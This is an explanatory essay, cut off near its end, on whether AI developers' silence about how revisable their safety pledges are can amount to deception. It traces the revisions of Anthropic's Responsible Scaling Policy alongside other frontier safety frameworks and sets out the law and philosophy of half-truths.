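# Can silence about how revisable a safety pledge is amount to deception?

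## The question and the background it needs

A safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, or not do, something to limit the risks of its AI. Several large developers have made pledges of the form "we will pause if X", where X might be a test result showing that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer can normally revise its pledge later, and may say little about its power to do so.

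Suppose a developer publishes the sentence in January. In June its tests suggest that X is close. In July the board replaces "will pause" with "will consider pausing", and in August the model reaches X and training continues. The company never broke a pledge that was in force. Yet a reader who took the January sentence as a limit on the company's conduct, and who chose a product, a job or an investment partly because of it, has some reason to feel misled. It is much less clear whether the company deceived that reader under US law. Companies often change their policies and most adults know it, so perhaps the company need not say that it might. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing has become expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to change it. Readers can't judge what the promise is worth without knowing how easily the company can rewrite it.

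Two properties of a pledge are at issue. Revisability is how easily, by whom and on what notice its maker can change or withdraw it. Conditionality concerns the facts on which keeping it depends, such as whether competitors make the same pledge. (Competitors' conduct was the main reason that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave for rewriting its own policy in February 2026.)

### Frontier safety frameworks

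The most detailed pledges appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

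Under a typical framework, the developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to a novice trying to make a known biological agent. It tests its models against that threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it listed in advance, tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run it) and restricting what users can get it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these arrangements "if-then commitments". Some developers add a last step in case the safeguards fall short. In its framework, for example, Meta writes "we will stop development" for a model that reaches its critical risk threshold and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate.

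METR found that eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and all twelve include provisions for updating the policy. Developers are therefore seldom completely silent about revision. The dispute is over how much they disclose and how prominently, since a statement that the policy will evolve discloses much less than a warning that the company may drop its pledge to pause before the pledge ever applies.

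Anthropic has given several reasons for publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the RSP as a "voluntary framework" and says it has worked as a "forcing function", meaning that publicly stated goals push the company to meet them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) adds that it wanted to offer an example other developers might draw on. Both purposes depend on people taking the text seriously. Staff who expect management to rewrite a deadline will feel little pressure to meet it, and a rival has little reason to copy a restraint it expects the developer to drop. So a developer can have respectable motives for wanting its pledge to look firm.

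There is now a legal reason as well. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It lets them amend the framework if they publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Four complaints about a pledge

People who object to a developer's handling of a pledge may have any of four things in mind, and they often run them together.

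The simplest is that the developer broke it. The pledge is still in force, so a breach can be shown by comparing its text with the developer's conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines this problem for the eight commitments that the White House secured from fifteen AI companies in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Breaches can also be small. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had fallen short of the letter of its own policy in a few places, including by finishing a round of evaluations three days late.

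Changing a pledge openly is different from hiding the change, though a critic may still think the change unwise or self-serving. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, and it lists them publicly with explanations and, for several, a marked-up comparison with the previous text. How much this openness helps depends on when a person read the policy. A person who first reads it in 2026 can see that there have been nine versions in under three years and that a tenth may follow, but anyone who relied on the first version had no such list.

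A developer might also never have meant to keep its pledge. This insincerity makes the pledge false on the day it is published, whatever happens afterwards. Consumer law has long dealt with a similar practice in selling. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1983), the main federal consumer-protection agency, treats bait-and-switch selling as deceptive because the advertised offer is not genuine. Proving insincerity means proving what the speaker intended, which usually requires internal documents or testimony.

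The remaining complaint is that the developer left unclear how revisable or conditional the pledge was. A developer innocent of the other complaints can still be open to this one. It may have meant every word, kept the pledge for years and announced each amendment on the day it took effect, yet still have let its first readers believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Assessing this complaint means comparing what the audience took the pledge to promise when they read it with the freedom the developer had kept at that time. A later rewrite may expose a gap between the two but doesn't create it, so even a pledge that is never rewritten could have been misleading from the start, although few people would then have cause to complain. The question of whether silence about revisability can amount to deception concerns this complaint alone, and breaches, amendments and doubtful sincerity are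 relevant only as evidence.

### Half-truths, omissions and related terms

A man selling a house tells a buyer that it has never flooded. This is true, but the builders finished the house last month. His statement is a half-truth: literally true, but misleading because it leaves out a qualification the buyer needs. If he had never mentioned flooding, and leaving out the house's age had not made anything else he said misleading, his silence would have been a pure omission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Consumer law starts from a similar position, since the FTC accepts that not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped. But consumer law more readily treats conduct as a statement. Merely offering a product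 for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who keeps quiet about a defect can deceive without saying anything about quality.

The pledge "we will pause if X" resembles the seller's remark about flooding. The developer has chosen to speak about its future conduct without mentioning that it can rewrite the pledge, just as the seller left out the completion date. But while the buyer naturally assumes that "never" covers some years of weather, the reader of a company policy may already assume that companies revise their policies. Readers who assume this are not misled by the silence. Whether the silence misleads therefore depends on what the audience already takes for granted, and three further terms help in examining that.

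Net impression is the overall message that a reasonable member of the audience takes from a communication, regardless of what its sentences literally mean. Information is material if it is important to the audience's decision, whether that is a consumer's choice or conduct or an investor's assessment of a security. Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "we care deeply about safety", so the law imposes no liability for it.

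### Who enforces what

No single American authority polices the honesty of corporate promises. Enforcement depends on which law applies, and that depends largely on who was listening.

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the FTC can enforce it, because courts declined to let private citizens sue under the Act, as Gilles recounts in *The Private Attorney General in a Time of Hyper-Polarized Politics*. Voluntary pledges are not exempt. When the White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, many commentators described them as unenforceable, but the law firm Kelley Drye disagreed in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. The firm pointed to the many FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. It argued that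 "wiggle room" in the wording would not necessarily save a company, because the agency looks at the message an ordinary consumer receives. This is a good argument about broken pledges, but it applies less easily to a pledge that a company amended before breaking it. The firm also conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, which give judges little chance to test the theory.

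In 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal is not about safety pledges. However, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the draft restates the general test for deception, including deception by omission, and confirms that AI products are not exempt from it.

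State attorneys general are the second set of enforcers, and currently the more active against AI companies. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general to act against unfair or deceptive practices, though coverage and remedies vary, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. These statutes, known as UDAP laws, give an attorney general two advantages over an ordinary plaintiff: the power to demand documents before suing, and less to prove. A victim suing for fraud under the common law had to show that the seller knowingly made a false statement in order to defraud, and that the victim relied on it and suffered damage. According to Open Casebook, an attorney general suing under a UDAP law need not prove intent or reliance. That difference matters a good deal when the maker of a pledge was sincere but vague. In October 2026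 eight states sued OpenAI under laws of this type, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees statements that affect the price of shares and other securities. Investors can also sue, because the courts have read a private right of action into the main anti-fraud provision. As the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*, the SEC can pursue a company for leaving required information out of its periodic reports even if the omission makes no other statement misleading, but private investors suing under the anti-fraud rule cannot. Stricter rules cover the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over a fact missing from that statement if the law required the company to include it.

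Private plaintiffs thus appear in both fields, as investors under federal securities law and as consumers under many of the state UDAP laws.

### Who is listening

A developer posts its framework on a public website, where very different people read it, and their legal positions are far from equal.

Buyers have the broadest protection. Under the FTC's test, a misleading claim counts if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. This covers how a person uses a chatbot as well as whether they pay for one. The agency judges a message aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so the same paragraph might mislead subscribers but not corporate customers with legal departments.

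Investors come next, and there may soon be more of them. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on the cover that the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, so statements about safety are now part of an offer of stock.

The law protects employees less evenly. Some people join a developer, or stay, because of what it has pledged. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation when they report violations of the act or substantial dangers to public safety, including to the state's attorney general, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. That doesn't help an employee who took the job believing that a pledge was permanent. Such an employee would probably have to rely on a claim for breach of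 contract or for common-law fraud, which requires proof of a knowing falsehood.

Pledges may affect policymakers more than any other readers. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, so for a time the pledges took the place of laws that might have been passed. A legislator may see less urgency in a bill because the industry has promised restraint. If the promise turns out to be weaker than it seemed, the legislator has no claim under consumer or securities law, having bought neither a product nor shares. Legislators can instead pass laws such as SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The prohibition is not limited to statements that reach buyers or investors.

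The general public bears the risks that these pledges address, whether or not they use the product. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company told investors at great length what could go wrong for them and told everyone else little. A member of the public who is neither a customer nor a shareholder must mostly rely on a public official to act. California's attorney general did so in November 2026, filing a suit calling OpenAI a public nuisance and, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), accusing it of deceptive safety claims.

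## What the pledges said about their own revision

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and it contains both a promise to pause and a warning that the policy will change. They are one page apart. On the first page Anthropic called the policy a framework "that will evolve over time". On the second, in bold type, it wrote "we commit to pause", promising to stop scaling, hold back new models from release, or do both if its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. (Scaling means making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better algorithms.)

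Those procedures were grouped into ascending AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. The company had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

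### Version 1.0

In the bold sentence, Anthropic wrote that its commitment to follow the ASL scheme "thus implies" the commitment to pause, which makes the pause a consequence of the scheme. Anthropic's lawyer could argue that the pause was therefore only as durable as the scheme, and that Anthropic had said on page one that the scheme would evolve.

The problem with this argument is that most of the warnings about change concern technical content. Anthropic expected its early sketch of the higher levels to bear little resemblance to the final version, and it expected to adjust its tests as it learned more. It was more confident about the structure. It hoped the broad framework could scale to extremely powerful AI, and it designed the scheme so that guardrails would "always" govern the next model. It described its ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage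 its finances so that it could afford a pause. Someone who read this would expect new levels and better tests, but would have much less reason to expect Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause.

The procedure for changing the policy is on page ten. Anthropic's board of directors had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic promised to record updates in the document before implementing them. It expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a level or slightly modifying the evaluations.

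Anthropic allowed for an exception directly below that forecast. It could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would itself help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governmental authorities, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

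Strictly, the text does not limit the board. It says most updates will be incremental, so some may not be, and it does not restrict large changes to emergencies. But it mentions substantial loosening only in connection with a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, and an ordinary reader could easily assume that substantial loosening is limited to such cases.

Footnote 5 also supports this reading, though its importance can be overstated. It is attached to the definition of ASL-2 models, which compares what a model can tell a user with what a search engine can. In the footnote, Anthropic explained that it measured a model's risk against a baseline that excludes other advanced AI systems. A model first classed as ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 if defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available, but availability through other companies' language models would not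 count. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic added that catastrophic risk from other developers' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

Footnote 5 is a rule for sorting models into levels. It doesn't restrict the board's power to amend the policy or commit Anthropic to pausing regardless of what rivals do, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic bound itself to. It is better evidence of what a careful reader might infer, because its reasoning applies more broadly than the rule itself. A person who had read both the footnote and the emergency exception would probably have concluded that ordinary commercial competition was not a ground for loosening the policy.

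### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Over the next twenty months Anthropic made several changes to its policy but left the promise to pause unchanged. The change log in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists them. In version 2.0, in October 2024, the company turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing without automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between some evaluations from three months to six. In version 2.1, in March 2025, it dropped version 1.0's commitment to define each new level's tests before reaching the level below. In version 2.2, in May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

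Anthropic gave a reason for each of these changes, and some of the reasons are good. For example, a three-month cycle had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Still, by 2025 Anthropic had dropped one explicit commitment and narrowed another, which is more than version 1.0's forecast of incremental change would suggest.

The headline pledge became, if anything, firmer. In the executive summary and introduction of version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had put measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. This standard is absolute, because the acceptable level of risk does not depend on what competitors do. The summary does call the policy "iterative", but it does not mention competitors as a reason for lowering the standard.

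Section 7.1.7 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on page thirteen, gives the amendment procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. A footnote covers the case where a rival passes, or is about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

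Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. They read the 2023 emergency exception as narrow and say the second version of the policy broadened it. In 2023, Anthropic's example was a rogue state and an imminent global catastrophe. By version 2.2, any frontier developer could trigger the clause, and Anthropic no longer promised to consult government authorities before loosening its own rules. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old policy's commitments were conditional in principle.

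They are right about the text of version 2.2. In the footnote, the company specifies the event, its likely response and its reasoning, which is far more informative than saying that the policy will evolve. But the footnote is very easy to miss in a sixteen-page document. A journalist or job applicant who read only the two-page summary would have seen an unconditional commitment and not known about the condition.

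### Version 3.0 and Anthropic's reasons for it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever others do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic wrote of these more demanding industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

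The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

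In the accompanying announcement Anthropic described three difficulties that had compounded each other:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
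- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because under the old rules doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

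The announcement also bears on whether earlier readers had fair warning of the change, which is a separate question from whether these reasons justify it. Anthropic wrote that in 2023 it had "recognized" that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve unilaterally, and had hoped that by the time they were needed the world would see the danger and governments would help. Version 1.0 does warn that the higher levels might need technical breakthroughs and years of planning. But it said that if Anthropic could not build a safeguard, it would pause until it could, whether or not governments helped. If the 2026 account is accurate, the pledge was realistic partly because of an expectation about other people's conduct that the pledge left out. However, the passage is a retrospective list of hopes, written to explain a change of course, so it is limited evidence of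 what the company believed in 2023.

A second problem concerns the footnote in version 2.2, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival moved first. By the company's own account, that situation had not yet arisen in February 2026, so the board rewrote the policy using its ordinary power to amend, which had no stated conditions, rather than the footnote. A reader who found the footnote in 2025 and took it for a full account of when competition could weaken the policy would have underestimated how revisable the pledge was. A specific disclosure can mislead in this way if it describes a narrow exception but mentions the broader power to amend only in a sentence about procedure.

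In its defence, Anthropic did not use version 3.0 to remove existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund stress. They describe the change as a shift of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protection, which it might lower if competitors did not match it, and now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also think it would have been worse to keep the pause in the written policy and then invoke the escape clause, because that would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

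### What version 3.4 tells a reader

The closest thing to the old pledge is now in an appendix on competitors, where Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts. Neither promise applies in a tight race with careless competitors, the case that worried Anthropic most. The company also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

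The appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, states that the listed commitments do not stop the company from taking cautionary action elsewhere, and that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases they do not cover. Anthropic first added language to this effect in April, explaining on its updates page that it had always been free under version 3 to pause when it saw fit and was only making this clearer. That is accurate, but the 2023 policy obliged the company to pause, whereas the 2026 policy leaves pausing to its discretion outside the two situations in the appendix.

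A company can also revise a pledge without editing the sentence that contains it. Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research. It revised that threshold in April and again in July. The July threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons likely related to automation. Constant or slowing overall progress would not count as acceleration, even if the company estimated that progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it conceded that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Whatever its motive, Anthropic changed the conditions for a pause twice in under five months without changing the promise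 to delay.

Anthropic's promise of advance notice has weakened slightly. In version 2.2, it promised to publish a new version before any changes took effect. Since version 3.0, it has promised to publish "prior to or on its effective date", so same-day notice is enough. None of the amendment clauses that appear here, from version 1.0 onward, sets a minimum number of days, and under all of them the Trust is consulted but cannot veto a change. The record kept after changes has improved, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supplements the change log and the updates page with a section on changes to the policy since the previous such report.

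The most candid statement about revision concerns a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach it. This addresses a sceptical reader's main question, which is whether the company will move a target that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, with its original wording. One goal, on finding ways around the company's own safeguards, had a target date of January 2027 and a note that the company had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic completed it in October 2026. The note was only a sentence long, and version 1.0 attached nothing like it to the promise to pause.

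### Shorter statements of the same pledge

Few people read a twenty-page policy, and many more learn about it from an announcement or a summary. Anthropic's two early summaries of the RSP differ sharply in what they disclose.

Anthropic (2023) was more open about change in its launch post than in the bold sentence of the policy itself. It wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, and it named the board and the Trust as involved in any amendment. It emphasised that the commitments were "our current best guess", and that rapid iteration and course correction would almost certainly be necessary. Anyone who read to the end of the post knew that the company expected to revise its policy soon and often, but could not have known that a course correction might remove the pause.

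Anthropic took a different tone in its submission to the British government, which had been encouraging developers to adopt such policies. On the page titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The page does not mention the update procedure, the emergency exception or the expectation of change, nor does it repeat the launch post's phrase about a best guess.

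"Unilaterally" could mean that Anthropic adopted the policy on its own initiative, without waiting for a law or an agreement, or that it would follow the policy regardless of what others did. The page supports the first reading well enough, since it also said Anthropic hoped other laboratories would adopt the same standard. But an official deciding how urgently to regulate could reasonably have read it the second way, and in 2026 Anthropic used the same word to describe what it could not promise. Of all Anthropic's early statements, this page comes closest to real silence about revision, and its readers were officials considering what to require of developers. They could, however, have read the full policy, which was public.

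Short statements of this kind are still appearing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a set of voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time" (Amodei, 2026). The word "hope" shows that the steps are provisional. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported one of them, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a larger promise than anything in version 3.4, but its only condition is the company's own belief, and it comes with no procedure or notice.

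### Other developers and joint commitments

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals. Its April 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework* added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause resembles Anthropic's footnote but has tighter limits. The two differ more clearly in placement, since OpenAI put its clause in the body of the framework and described it in the public announcement.

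Google DeepMind went further by saying in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It explained that some mitigations do society little good unless all the relevant developers apply them. It published this reasoning as a condition of its policy a year before the same reasoning appeared in Anthropic's rewrite. The company also said that it expected the framework to evolve substantially. Readers could therefore learn specifically what its adoption of the protocols might depend on, but only in general terms that the framework would change.

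Joint commitments tend to disclose less, perhaps because many companies had to agree on the wording. The White House commitments of 2023 state that they would last until regulation took over, but not whether a signer could change its mind sooner or would have to announce that it had. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, disclose more. The signers promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They also stated that their approaches might evolve and that they would publicly explain any changes and the reasons for them.

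In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on the newest joint pledge, a set of voluntary standards that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules. A voluntary pledge is one that nobody can force a company to make, but the word "voluntary" does not specify how the company may withdraw or whether it will tell anyone.

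### The pledges compared

The table sets out what each text told its readers when it was current. "The Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Pledge | Stated revision procedure | Stated conditions | Notice promised | Where the qualification appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP version 1.0 (2023) | Board approves after consulting the Trust | Substantial loosening envisaged in an extreme emergency | Update recorded before implementation | General warning on page 1; procedure and emergency on page 10 |
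| Anthropic, launch post (2023) | Board approves after consulting the Trust | None | None | Final paragraphs |
| Anthropic, page for the UK government | None | None | None | Nowhere on the page |
| Anthropic, RSP version 2.2 (2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves, consulting the Trust | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | New version published before changes take effect | Section 7.1.7 and its footnote, page 13 |
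| Anthropic, RSP version 3.4 (2026) | As in version 2.2 | Promises delay only with a clear lead, or if relevant rivals have strong safeguards | New version published on or before its effective date | Introduction, section 4 and appendix A |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Internal safety group reviews proposed changes | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public acknowledgement of an adjustment | Body of the framework and announcement |
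| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | General expectation that it will evolve | Adoption may depend on other developers | No fixed period | Body of the framework |
| White House commitments (2023) | None | Intended to last until comparable regulation | None | Body of the document |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Approaches may evolve | Each company sets its own thresholds | Public updates with reasons; no fixed period | Body of the document |

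Of the documents in the table, only Anthropic's page for the British government and the White House commitments come close to silence about revision, and the White House text at least gives an intended end date. Version 1.0, the launch post and the Seoul commitments told readers in general terms to expect change, and Anthropic's also said who would decide on it. Version 2.2 and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks were specific about rivals. Version 3.4 is specific enough that a reader can work out when Anthropic promises to delay and when it does not.

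"Silence" is too strong a word for version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which most of the argument is about. Anthropic disclosed that the policy would change, named the body that would approve the changes and promised to record them first. It did not say how far the changes could go. It never told readers that the board could withdraw the promise to pause even if that promise had never yet applied, or that pressure from ordinary competitors might be the reason. A complaint about version 1.0 has to rest on these omissions and on the forecast of incremental updates, which made them harder to notice.

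## How a promise can mislead through what it leaves unsaid

A stranger in a small town asks a local the way to a restaurant. The local gives accurate directions but doesn't mention that the restaurant is closed, so the stranger sets off believing it is open. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, uses this example to explain the thinking behind the half-truth rule, but allows that the local has not necessarily committed fraud.

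In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how mistakes like the stranger's come about. He argued that people in conversation normally try to cooperate, and that listeners count on this. One of his maxims is to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. The local knows that the stranger wants to eat, and a cooperative local would mention that the restaurant was closed. This one didn't, so the stranger concludes that it is open. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature, something a speaker conveys without literally saying it.

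A reader of "we commit to pause if X" can reason in the same way. The company knows that readers want to learn what it will do if X happens. If pausing also depended on competitors, or if the board could delete the promise a week before X, a cooperative writer would have said so. Since the writer didn't, the reader assumes that the promise has no such important conditions. The reader doesn't assume this about unimportant conditions, because nobody expects a company to list exceptions like an earthquake destroying its offices.

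Speakers can cancel an implicature, which is something they suggest without saying. A local who tells a visitor that a restaurant is on Elm Street implies that it is open, but he could add "but it's closed" without contradicting himself. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the local were leading a tour of the town's former restaurants, nobody would take his directions to mean that dinner was available. A developer's best defence is that context cancels the implicature of its pledge, since readers already know companies revise their policies. This is a good answer to a reader who thought the text would never change, but a weaker one to a reader who thought the promise to pause would still be in force when it was needed, because a company that writes "we commit" is telling readers that this policy is firmer than most.

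Langevoort asks why a listener should assume anything beyond the literal truth of what she hears when the parties deal at arm's length, the speaker has reasons to conceal things, and she could ask questions first. He answers that the half-truth rule makes sense where listeners have grounds for trust and no practical way to ask. Most readers of a safety pledge are in that position, since they read it on a web page and can't question whoever wrote it. A government official or a large corporate customer often can ask, and so has less excuse for guessing.

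### One pledge in three wordings

Suppose the developer writes only "we will pause if X". Readers may infer that it now intends to pause, that it isn't waiting to see what rivals do, and that the promise will still be in force when X happens. The last inference is the least secure, because it depends on how long readers expect such policies to last.

Suppose a company writes "we will pause if X, and may revise this policy". Readers can no longer infer that the wording is final, and they can't fairly complain merely because the company changed something. But "revise" suggests adjustment, so they can still infer that the pause itself will survive. Similarly, a landlord who writes that the house rules may change has not warned the tenant that she may lose the flat. Readers also still don't know whether the pause depends on what rivals do.

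The third version is "we will pause if X, unless a rival does not". This stops readers from inferring that the pledge holds whatever rivals do. But a writer who mentioned one exception would presumably have mentioned others of similar importance, so readers may assume there are none. They might then be more confident than readers of the bare promise that the pledge will hold in every other case, including one where no rival has moved but the board would like to continue training. The developer has disclosed that its pledge is conditional but made it harder to see that the pledge can be revised. The footnote about rivals in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy carried the same risk.

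None of these wordings makes clear that the promise may be withdrawn before it applies. Adding fourteen words would fix this: "Our board can withdraw this promise at any time, including when X is close."

### Whether misleading is as wrong as lying

A developer that left out those fourteen words told no lie, and some philosophers think this matters morally. Jonathan Adler argued in a 1997 article that lying is generally worse than deliberately implying something false, partly because a listener who draws an inference shares responsibility for it. Jennifer Saul disagreed in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, a cook wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy. The guest asks whether the cook put any peanuts in the meal, and the cook truthfully says no because he used peanut oil instead. Saul finds it absurd to think better of him for avoiding a lie.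 Clea Rees went further in 2014, arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits more of the listener's trust.

Saul's example shows that avoiding a literal falsehood doesn't excuse a person who sets out to deceive. It is less helpful for judging a developer that didn't mean to mislead anyone but failed to think about how readers would take its words. Adler's point about shared responsibility is stronger in that case.

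Most people seem to agree with Adler. Langevoort reports psychological research suggesting that people find half-truths less blameworthy than outright lies, and feel less guilty about telling them because the words were technically true. The law supports this view only in part. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a witness asked about his own Swiss bank accounts replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means to mislead. According to FindLaw's summary, the Court thought the questioner was responsible for asking precisely enough to get the information. That reasoning depends on a lawyer being present to ask a follow-up question. The civil law of deceit protects people who usually have no such lawyer, and it has long treated some half-truths as fraud.

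### Promises and hidden conditions

The legal scholars Ayres and Klass point out in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* that breaking a promise is different from lying. Someone who breaks a promise has not misstated a fact by breaking it. But a promise usually also conveys that the speaker intends to keep it, and this can be false when she makes the promise.

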